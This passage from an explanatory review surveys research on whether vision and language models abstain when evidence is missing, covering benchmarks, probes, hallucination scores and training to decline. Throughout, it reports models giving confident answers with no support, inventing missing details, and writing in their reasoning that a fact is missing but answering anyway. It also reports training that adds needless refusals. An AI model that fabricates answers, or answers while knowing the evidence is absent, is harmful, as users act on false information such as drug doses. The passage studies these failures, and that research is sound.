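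They report mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0 percent. These rates are shares of all the samples, including the quarter with the correct image, so 75 percent is the highest possible rate and means that a model answered on every unsuitable image. Multiplying a rate by 4/3 gives the share of unsuitable images on which the model answered anyway. The table shows this share for five of the models, with three ways of handling the images.

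| Model | Ordinary prompt | Model asked to classify the image | Separate detector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.9% | 16.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 23.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.1% | 13.2% | 8.5% |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 99.9% | 100% | 8.0% |

The strong models could usually recognise an unsuitable image when the prompt asked about it, but not the small and much older BLIP2.

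The first column probably overstates the problem. The judge for the ordinary prompt checked only whether the reply expressed uncertainty, so it counted a correct description of the unrelated image as a mirage. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate works out to 98 percent. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, used a judge that also read a caption of the image shown, and found a rate of 45 percent for the same model. An instruction to answer directly doubled that rate to 90 percent.

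The detector uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts an image and a text into lists of numbers that are similar if the two belong together. It divides the image into patches and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, the detector compares every patch with the question and averages the ten best matches. If the image shows what the question is about, some patches should match better and better in the later layers. The detector then calculates

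score = 0.50 × final match + 0.25 × late match + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope,

where the final match compares the whole image with the question, the gain is the late match minus the early match, and the slope is the trend across all layers. A low score means that the system withholds the answer. The version in the table also uses pixel statistics, the type of image and the model's own classification.

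The layer-by-layer analysis contributes little to the score. Miah and colleagues measure performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen matching pair above a mismatched one. The final match alone reached 0.824, slightly higher than the full formula's 0.814. When the mismatched pairs swapped one chest X-ray for another, the formula scored 0.497, which is no better than chance. CLIP evidently matches a question about lungs to chest X-rays in general, but not to the specific X-ray the question refers to.

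The formula also blocks many questions that the models could have answered. It correctly sorted 83.5 percent of samples into matching, unrelated and blank. Wrongly accepted images account for 7.5 percentage points of the 16.5 percent error, which leaves 9 points. The detector almost never missed a blank image, so most of those 9 points must be matching images that it rejected. Matching images were only 25 percent of the samples, so it may have blocked up to 36 percent of the questions that the models could have answered.

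### Events behind a wall or after the video ends

Often the model has some of the evidence but not enough. *TRAPSBench* consists of 1,404 pairs of answerable and unanswerable cases from a physics simulator, which supplies the true outcome for every answerable one. In 202 pairs, a wall in the unanswerable video hides the outcome, such as where a ball ends up after a collision. In another 500, the unanswerable video stops before a die settles, a seesaw tips or a ball finishes bouncing through a field of pegs. These events are so sensitive to tiny differences that nobody could predict the result from the frames. The other pairs use one complete video and change the question, either by asking for a detail that the video can't reveal or by including a false premise, such as a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

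The standard prompt tells the model that it is part of a robot and asks for a brief analysis and a final answer. The guided prompt adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" if there isn't enough evidence. This instruction raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention recall from 30 to 83 percent, and GPT-5's from 10 to 57 percent at its high reasoning setting. Both still abstained on fewer than 5 percent of answerable cases. Recall for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, rose from 43 to 76 percent, but its needless abstentions also rose, from 2.8 to 25.6 percent.

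Much of the failure under the standard prompt may therefore come from models complying with a request for an answer. Complying still does harm, because the unsupported answers usually describe something that is not in the video. The researchers found this in 87 to 99 percent of the roughly 100 unsupported answers they examined from each of six models.

The researchers trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B to test whether the model registers missing evidence even when it answers. A probe could succeed just by recognising a wall, so they trained it on one kind of case and tested it on another. A probe trained on hidden outcomes separated questions with false premises from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.91, although those questions involved no wall. It worked nearly as well on cases where the model had confidently given an unsupported answer. Other combinations were weaker, down to 0.57, and all the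 figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of 37 layers after seeing the test results.

*TRAPSBench* then changed the activations directly, pushing them in the direction associated with missing evidence. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on answerable videos from 11 to 54 percent under the guided prompt, but only from 0 to 1 percent under the standard prompt. *TRAPSBench* interprets this to mean that the model carries a signal of missing evidence but the standard prompt stops it from expressing that signal. The standard prompt did not block the effect in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, whose abstention rose from 13 to 50 percent. The experiment shows that the signal influences how often models abstain, but not that strengthening it would make them better at choosing when to abstain, because here it produced abstentions on questions they could have answered.

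What prompts a model to abstain without being told to? The table gives abstention recall under the standard prompt, in percent.

| Model | Wall hides the outcome | Video stops early | Question asks for an unobservable detail | Question has a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1 | 42.7 | 40.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.8 | 16.9 | 30.7 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 13.5 | 11.6 | 44.9 | 82.3 |
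| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 1.3 | 6.4 | 17.0 | 14.9 |

Most of the models detected flaws in the question far more readily than gaps in the video. A model can often detect a false premise from the text alone, as in a question about the weight of a colour, but a video that stops early looks normal up to its last frame.

Some visible obstacles are also easier to detect from a model's activations than others. A simple classifier applied to Qwen3-VL-8B's activations detected 89 percent of the cases in which a wall hid the outcome, but 47 percent of those under a bridge and 34 percent of those at a tunnel exit. For dice that had not yet settled, it detected 7 percent. Similarly, models did better on written records when the document included a statement that it was incomplete.

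### Seeing one of two actions

The videos that stop early are shorter than the complete ones, so a model could react to length instead of content. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes that clue by showing the model a fixed number of still frames and varying which ones. In one of its 579 real scenes, somebody switches on a lamp and opens a notebook, and the question is which happened first. Two frames from the start and two from the end show that both things happened, but not in which order. Four frames that include the moments in between show the order too.

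The prompt explicitly tells the model to answer "UNCLEAR" unless the images establish the order of both actions, and not to assume that an unseen action came earlier or later. The table shows how often nine of the 19 tested configurations got the order right when the frames established it, and how often they correctly withheld an answer when the frames didn't. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before answering. The last three models are closed and also ran with reasoning on.

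| Model | Order correct | Withheld: neither action shown | Withheld: one shown | Withheld: both shown, order missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 50.0% | 1.5% | 16.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 56.6% | 86.8% | 64.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6% | 74.4% | 6.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 93.3% | 79.6% | 52.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0% | 91.0% | 50.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Thinking | 95.0% | 91.5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
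| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 98.2% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.1% |

When the frames showed neither action, Qwen3-VL-32B usually declined to say which came first. When they showed one, it almost always gave an order, even though the frames still didn't establish it. Because the columns contain different scenes, Feng and colleagues also made 1,053 inputs that change only which actions are visible within a scene. Showing one action instead of neither reduced correct abstention by 19 to 75 percentage points in the open models, except for one that almost never abstained anyway, and by 4 to 9 points in the closed models.

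A partial view gives the model something to reason from, as an invented price did in the maths problems. Many of the open models tended to answer that the visible action came first. Five of the six instruction models tested still put the two actions in order in 69 to 100 percent of the cases where they had correctly answered, to a separate question, that only one action was established.

When the models chose the same action after the researchers swapped the answer letters, they were right more often than chance, naming the true first action 58 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of gap. The frames evidently contained some evidence about the order, enough to support a guess but not a confident statement. A benchmark that forces a choice between the two orders would count these guesses as understanding.

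Thinking helped most where a partial view had hurt performance most. With thinking, Qwen3-VL-32B withheld an answer about 45 points more often when one or both actions were visible. Needless "UNCLEAR" answers hardly increased. In *TRAPSBench*, however, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL abstained less than the ordinary version. Feng and colleagues suggest that their prompt explains the difference, because it states a condition the model can check step by step.

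Thinking also introduced new mistakes. If the first frame already showed the result of one action, thinking models tended to infer that this action had come first. The benchmark counts this as an error because the question covers only what happens within the recording, and the result may have been there before the recording began. The rule is subtle, and many people would make the same inference, but the closed models abstained on 80 to 94 percent of these inputs, compared with 11 to 57 percent for the open thinking models.

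### Training a model to decline

Ordinary training gives a model surprisingly little reason to look at an image. It lowers a quantity called the loss, which is smaller when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images. With *Q* for the question, *V* for the image and *A* for the answer, the difference in their loss is

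H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*).

H measures the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "no" 95 percent of the time and the image always determines the answer. Ignoring the image raises the average loss by only 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training never penalizes a model for answering confidently when it gets one.

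The remedy is to include blank and mismatched images in training. Ahmed and colleagues show the model each training question four times. It learns to answer when given the correct image and to decline when given a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or an image of another kind. An earlier stage trains the model to match questions with the right images, but without the declining examples, this stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0 to 72.6 percent.

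The full method reduced mirages in all ten models tested, from 45.0–88.2 percent of unsuitable images to 2.9–18.1 percent. The table gives averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image and error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank: mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of another kind: mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the right kind: mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image: needless abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

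The improvement carried over to subjects left out of training, but less reliably to other kinds of unsuitable image. A model trained to decline only blank images stopped producing mirages for them but still answered on 91.6 percent of wrong images. A model trained instead to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images had an overall mirage rate of 77.3 percent.

Wrong images of the right kind remain the hard case, and some may be impossible to detect. If the owner asks about a fracture and the file contains another dog's hip, the X-ray answers the question as asked, but nothing in it shows whose hip it is. Ahmed and colleagues looked for wrong images that showed what the question was about and found only 2 in 3,000 training pairs. But their human annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 replies to wrong images of the right kind, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images. The automatic judge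 also labeled too many replies as mirages, so the true mirage rates are probably lower both before and after training.

Needless abstention varied from 3.5 to 25.0 percent among the four runs, which differed only in their random seed. The runs with the fewest mirages abstained needlessly the most, so part of the improvement is greater caution. Placing a separate image-matching detector in front of the untrained model reduced mirages to 6.0 percent, the same as one of the trained versions, with a similar number of needless abstentions. When the image was correct, that trained version still answered more questions correctly, 45.4 percent compared with 38.4 percent.

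Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often images are wrong or blank. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 uploads are wrong images of the right kind. At the average rates in the table, training would prevent about one mirage and cause about 120 more needless abstentions. If the 10 images were blank, training would prevent seven mirages and still cause about 120 more needless abstentions, but a few lines of code can detect a black rectangle without training.

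## Why abstention differs from correctness and knowledge

A model that correctly answers a question about an X-ray it never received gets the same accuracy score as one that examined the X-ray and answered correctly. Accuracy depends on whether an answer matches the facts, but whether a model should abstain depends on whether the evidence supports any answer. A model's answer can be correct or incorrect both when the evidence is sufficient and when it isn't, and the owner who asks about prednisone could get the same reply, "100 mg", in all four cases.

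| | Right for the dog | Wrong for the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The owner says she weighs 20 kg, and she does. | The owner says she weighs 20 kg, but the scales are faulty and she weighs 30 kg. |
| Unsupported | The owner gives no weight, and she happens to weigh 20 kg. | The owner gives no weight, and she weighs 30 kg. |

The model should answer in the top row and abstain in the bottom row, but an accuracy score only distinguishes the columns. In the top right cell, the model made the best use of the evidence it had. Penalizing that answer would train the model not to rely on any weight that an owner reports. A wrong answer also doesn't always mean that the model should have abstained. If the owner gives 20 kg and the model replies "110 mg", the evidence supported an answer and the model miscalculated it.

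Suppose 100 owners ask for a dose for their dog, and 40 of them forget to give the dog's weight. Those 40 dogs weigh 10, 20, 30 or 40 kg in equal numbers. One model assumes 20 kg whenever the weight is missing, and another asks for it. Both get the 60 complete questions right. The first model also gets 10 of the incomplete ones right, so it scores 70 percent and the second scores 60. The extra ten points are luck, and the same assumption gives ten other dogs double their dose and 20 too little.

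A grader with one reply and one reference answer can't tell a lucky guess from a warranted answer, because the difference shows only when the owner of a different dog sends the same message. A test of abstention therefore needs to label whether the evidence is sufficient, as well as what the correct answer is.

### Missing evidence and missing knowledge

Sometimes a fact is missing only from the model's memory. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives the example of the Best Actor winner at the 1968 Academy Awards. The answer, Rod Steiger, is easy to look up, but the small model Qwen3-1.7B confidently names somebody else.

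Memory gaps are harder to test for than missing evidence. No model can know the dog's weight, because the prompt omits it, so the same response is right for all of them. When asked about the 1968 award, Qwen3-1.7B should abstain, but a model that remembers the winner should answer. A test designer can find missing evidence by reading the prompt, but can't read a model's memory and usually has to infer a gap there from a wrong answer.

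*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of gaps in what models remember, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. A second model grades the answers.

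The main score is

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions. Suppose that a model gets 4 of 10 questions right, 1 partially right and 3 wrong, and abstains on 2. Its index is 100 × (4 − 3)/10 = 10. If it had guessed on those two questions instead, the index would have risen to 30 with two right guesses, fallen to −10 with two wrong ones, and stayed at 10 with one of each. Guessing therefore pays, on average, only if the guess is more likely right than wrong.

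Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right. In the example it is 3/6, or 50 percent. The name is easy to misread as the share of all questions that the model got wrong. According to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a news article from April, GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy at 57 percent but a hallucination rate of 86 percent, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to 86 percent of the remaining 43 percent of questions, or about 37 in every 100 questions overall.

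The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If the model in the example learned the answers to the two questions it had declined, it would have 6 right, 1 partially right and the same 3 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 50 to 75 percent because the denominator would shrink from 6 to 4. The index describes the change better, since it would rise from 10 to 30.

When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth with a score of 0. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the most correct answers, 39 percent each, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 percent.

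Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy or that it had made public. The new version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, then Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

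Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68 percent. Since the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it must have got about 22 percent wrong. Carbon's index and its hallucination rate of 11 percent imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Fable recalled more facts than Carbon but gave more than four times as many false answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, because it declined to answer many questions. It wasn't in the top three, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

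None of these scores measures whether a model notices missing evidence, because the test deliberately excludes questions with missing evidence. The program that writes the questions checks that each has a single answer and contains all the context it needs. It rejected a question about how much a copper mine would produce at a certain copper price because it was ambiguous. A sufficiently well-informed model should answer every question that remains.

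### Accuracy and abstention across models

Models that are better at answering are sometimes, but not always, better at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the two skills on individual datasets in *AbstentionBench*, using models from early 2025 and before. On grade-school arithmetic problems, some of which had been cut down to the final question, the more accurate models tended to have higher abstention recall. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current affairs, the more accurate models tended to abstain less often when the answer had changed since their training.

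The arithmetic result makes sense if solving a problem and finding its gap involve the same work. To do a calculation, a model has to identify the quantities it needs, and in the process it may find that one is missing. Recalling a fact is different because the question looks the same whether or not the memorized answer is still correct. A model that has firmly memorized who held an office in 2023 will be right if that person is still in office and wrong if they have left, so a better memory can make the model more likely to give an outdated answer.

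Differences in readiness to answer could also produce the FreshQA pattern. A model that rarely abstains skips few questions it could have answered, which raises its accuracy if the grader counts needless abstentions as mistakes. But it also abstains less often when it should. One model could therefore score higher on accuracy and lower on abstention than another with the same knowledge.

These comparisons show that a high accuracy score is a poor substitute for measuring abstention, because more accurate models can be better or worse at abstaining than less accurate ones, depending on the questions. They don't show how a single model's abstention would change as it became more accurate, because the models compared differ in many other ways.

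### Confidence and answerability

A common way to make a model abstain is to calculate its confidence in an answer and withhold the answer if the confidence is low. This method handles both wrong answers and unanswerable questions only if low confidence indicates both. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, July 2026) tested that assumption on five open models from 2024 with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

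The questions came from SelfAware, a dataset that mixes factual questions with questions that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. Each model answered 150 questions of each kind, except Qwen2.5-3B, which answered 120 of each. This produced three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

For each question, Wagner recorded the model's answer confidence and its hidden state. Answer confidence was measured by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token's distribution, which is higher the more evenly the model spreads its probability. The hidden state was the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. Wagner then trained the same type of simple classifier on each signal, once to predict whether the model would answer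 an answerable question correctly and once to predict whether a question was answerable. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect) on questions held back from training.

| Model | Correctness, from confidence | Correctness, from hidden state | Answerability, from confidence | Answerability, from hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
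| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

In four of the five models, confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, but in all five it predicted poorly whether the question had an answer. Hidden states identified answerable questions almost perfectly, and in the three larger models they also predicted correctness well.

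For Gemma 2 2B, a single confidence threshold can't separate wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions, because their average scores are too close. On a standardised scale, confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. The score from the answerability classifier averaged 0.90 for correct answers, 0.86 for wrong ones and −0.90 for unanswerable questions. A system can therefore use the answerability score, but not the confidence score, to identify why it should withhold an answer.

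A classifier trained to separate answerable from unanswerable questions can be expected to group the questions a model answers correctly with those it answers wrongly, since both are labelled "answerable". Wagner therefore trained another version without the questions the model had answered wrongly. This version still placed those questions close to the correctly answered ones and separated them from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, so the grouping is a property of the activations and not only of the labels.

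The figures for correctness are less certain than those for answerability. The models got only 28 to 42 percent of the answerable questions right, which left few correct answers to learn from. For Qwen2.5-14B, the 95 percent interval on predicting correctness from confidence runs from 0.51 to 0.76. Wagner also measured confidence on only a single answer. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree might separate the groups better, but Wagner didn't test this.

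### What the probes detect

Much of the 0.99 AUROC comes from how SelfAware was built, so the score is weaker evidence than it seems that these models can distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions but fail to act on the distinction. The dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different words. Wagner trained a classifier only on the words of the questions, without a language model, and it reached 0.87.

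To remove this advantage, Wagner used CREPE, a collection of questions posted on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Annotators had marked about a quarter of them as based on a false premise. Wagner sampled 500 of these and 500 questions without a false premise, all from the same forum and similar dates. The table compares the range of AUROCs across the five models on the two datasets.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
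|---|---|---|
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Classifier on answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Model asked whether it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

On CREPE, the models were about as confident when a question had a false premise as when it didn't. Asking them outright whether the premise was false helped a little, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67 for four models. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.43, worse than chance, because it called nearly every question sound. A classifier using the hidden states did better, at 0.71, but still ranked 29 percent of pairs in the wrong order. A simpler method, using only the difference between the average activations for questions with and without false premises, did slightly better at 0.74 to 0.78.

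So hidden states contain some information about answerability beyond what the wording reveals, but much less than the SelfAware scores suggest. The classifiers also work on datasets they weren't trained on, which they shouldn't if they relied only on the vocabulary of one dataset. A classifier trained on SelfAware still reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, even though CREPE's questions are about everyday matters. Wagner also tested Gemma 2 2B with unanswerable questions about invented countries and matching questions about real ones. The SelfAware classifier scored 0.76 on these, and one trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware.

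Gemma's confidence was a good signal for the invented countries, with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model is less confident about unfamiliar names. Confidence is a poor signal when all the parts of a question are familiar and the problem is in how they fit together. In the prednisone question, for example, a dog, a steroid and a rate per kilogram are all familiar, so the words themselves give no reason for low confidence.

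Wagner credits two earlier papers with the finding that hidden states reveal answerability. Slobodkin and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, found that models gave overconfident answers to unanswerable questions even though their hidden states distinguished those questions from answerable ones. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used four datasets of questions about passages to find a direction in the activations of two open models that corresponds to unanswerability. The direction carried over to SelfAware and CREPE. Pushing the activations along it changed whether the models abstained, so it affects their behavior as well as corresponding to unanswerability. As with the video models in *TRAPSBench*, though, changing how often a model abstains doesn't by itself make it better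 at abstaining on the right questions.

In a November 2026 study, Kazei tested whether such probes detect a model's knowledge of itself or only features of the prompt. Suppose a test consists of easy questions about old events, which the model gets right, and questions about events after its training ended, which it gets wrong. A probe that seems to predict correctness could then be detecting the year in the question. Kazei wrote 784 questions that include a third kind, about obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as the 1968 award, which the model probably saw in training but tends to get wrong.

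Kazei then compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the prompt, such as its words, its length and any year it mentioned. When the task was to predict whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the probe's margin over the best of these classifiers was about 3 percentage points or less, which is within the noise. A probe could therefore look accurate on this task while adding almost nothing to what can be predicted from the question's text and category.

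Results were better for predicting whether a model that didn't answer correctly would refuse or give a wrong answer. The margin was 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Kazei points out that the first two results are to be expected. A model produces the refusal itself, so its activations just before the reply must somehow reflect whether it will refuse. Correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model needn't represent that relation at all.

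Some models seem to represent correctness. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the margin for predicting correctness was 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. The larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama's developers included a training stage that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This stage is a plausible cause of the difference, but Kazei didn't test that by training the same model with and without it.

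Qwen's refusals also show that a model can decline for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge. All 147 questions it refused were about events after the cutoff, and it usually refused with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It refused none of the 153 obscure questions, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. It had apparently learned to refuse when a question mentioned a recent date, rather than when it lacked the answer.

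Kazei tested what the refusal probe had found by pushing Qwen's activations along the probe's direction on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. With the strongest push, every reply began with the words of a refusal, but only 30 percent went on to refuse, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the reply to begin with those words, without changing the activations, had about the same effect. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all correct answers intact. The direction evidently controls how a reply opens, which is separate from whether the model knows the fact.

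Kazei's objection has less force when the gap is in the evidence. A model can't judge from the question alone whether it remembers who won an award, so a probe that reads only the question misses relevant information. But the model can judge whether a message contains a dog's weight from the message alone, so a probe that reads the prompt has access to the relevant information. The probe could still be using a shortcut, such as the vocabulary of unanswerable questions, instead of the relation between what the question needs and what the prompt contains. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the missing fact would test for this, because most of the vocabulary would be the same. Neither SelfAware nor CREPE consists of such pairs. The passage questions that Lavi, Milo and Geva used come closer, since the answer may be missing from a passage that is otherwise on topic.

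### Probabilities that sum to one

Some critics argue that language models can't represent ignorance at all, because of how they calculate their output. In its last step, a model turns a score *z* for each token in its vocabulary into a probability:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

These probabilities always sum to one, so on the critics' account, a model with no idea of the answer can only spread its probability across several tokens, as it does when several answers are equally good. Suppose one owner writes "Suggest a name for my dog" and another writes "What is my dog called?" A model could give Bella 30 percent, Luna 20 percent and Max 15 percent in both cases, even though all three names are fine suggestions for the first owner and the model has no evidence that any of them is the name of the second owner's dog. Someone looking only at the probabilities couldn't tell the two cases apart.

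The example is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the probabilities are for the next token of a reply, not for the possible names of a dog. In response to the second owner, a model can put 95 percent on "I" and continue with "don't know what your dog is called", expressing ignorance with a concentrated distribution instead of a spread-out one. In Kazei's data, Qwen's refusals were high-probability text, as fluent and assertive as its confident errors. The sum-to-one rule means only that a model becomes less likely to answer as it becomes more likely to abstain, which is what abstention requires.

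A model could learn "I don't know" as a phrase and still represent not knowing, just as it could learn "100 mg" as a phrase and still represent a dose. The critics can respond that no such state lies behind "I don't know", and some evidence supports them. Qwen3-1.7B refused on the basis of dates, and the models that Ling and colleagues tested chose "Cerulean" almost as readily as "Unknown". But the relevant test is whether a model says "I don't know" when the evidence is missing and answers when it isn't. Models do this imperfectly and to very different degrees, which would be odd if the output step made it impossible for all of them.

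The critics also overlook the computation before the last step. Wagner's classifiers extracted more information about answerability from the hidden states than from answer confidence, by a wide margin on SelfAware and a smaller one on CREPE. A model's hidden states can therefore contain evidence of a problem with a question that its confidence doesn't reflect.

It is harder to tell whether hidden states carry more information than the full final probability distribution, because Wagner's measure of confidence reduces that distribution to two numbers. A model calculates all its token probabilities from its last hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B, that state has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so the full distribution should in principle preserve nearly everything in the state. Most of the information is lost when a program picks one token or reduces the distribution to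 a single score. Earlier layers may hold information that the last layer lacks. Wagner read layers between 40 and 80 percent of the way through each model, but comparing them with two summary numbers can't show how much information the last layer lacks.

The critics are right about systems that withhold any answer whose probability falls below a threshold. In Wagner's data, that probability barely separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones that the model got wrong, and on CREPE it was nearly useless for finding false premises. Wagner's remedy is to set separate thresholds for confidence and answerability.

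## Reasoning models that notice a gap and still answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Signs that a question has no answer can appear in this trace as well as in the model's hidden states. Sometimes a model writes in the trace that a fact is missing but answers anyway.

To abstain on the prednisone question, a reasoning model has to detect that the dog's weight is missing, keep track of this while it reasons, decide not to give a dose, and state that decision in its reply. It can fail at any of these steps.

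| Step | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Detect | The trace goes straight to "5 × 20 = 100", and the 20 comes from nowhere. |
| Keep track | The trace says "suppose she weighs 20 kg" and later calls 20 kg her weight. |
| Decide | The trace says "her weight is missing, but the user wants a number". |
| State | The trace concludes that the dose depends on her weight, but the reply gives only the worked example. |

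All four failures can produce the same reply, "100 mg", but they need different fixes. For example, making a model more willing to abstain doesn't help if it never detects the gap.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Reasoning at length should help a model notice a gap, because a model that lists the quantities it needs ought to find that one is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by comparing two reasoning models with the models they came from. DeepSeek made R1 Distill Llama 70B by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on reasoning traces from its larger R1 model. s1.1 32B is Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct fine-tuned in much the same way. The two models in each pair share an architecture and their original training data, so neither can explain a difference between them.

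The reasoning models' abstention recall was 24 percent lower on average. F1 also fell, so any gain in precision didn't make up for the loss. Recall fell even on maths and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on. On the answerable questions in these subjects, s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5, so its fine-tuning had worked as intended. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have since replaced them all.

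Comparing two models can't show whether the extra training or the extra thinking is responsible, so Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long a single model, s1.1, could think. They cut off its reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made it give its final answer. Accuracy rose with the budget. Recall did not improve on the grade-school problems cut down to their final question, and it fell on UMWP, the maths problems with a missing condition. R1 Distill showed the same trend. Changing the "reasoning effort" setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, which are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the setting works.

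The judge in these experiments normally read only the final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave it the reasoning trace, it found more expressions of uncertainty, even though the final answers were definite. This suggests that the models noticed the gaps but answered anyway. However, the judge's precision also fell, meaning that it counted more responses to complete questions as abstentions. The problem was worst for s1.1, whose developers optimised it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length. A model that expresses doubt about every question will also do so about incomplete ones, so uncertainty in a trace is evidence that the model noticed a gap only if it is more common when something is missing.

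### Invented answers and endless reasoning

In August 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues looked more closely at what goes wrong in the reasoning traces in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting key information. One problem asks for (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) without defining ⊗. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information.

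Liu and colleagues sorted the responses into three classes. A correct abstention is an "I don't know" response. In a hallucinated answer, the model makes up the missing detail and completes the solution, as when one model added a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the problem. In what they call cognitive fixation, the model reaches the 10,000-token limit without a conclusion. One trace on the ⊗ problem keeps returning to the same phrase in the question, includes a remark that the problem might lack information, and then turns to whether the operation is associative. The table shows the percentage of responses in each class for three of the models on 284 unanswerable problems.

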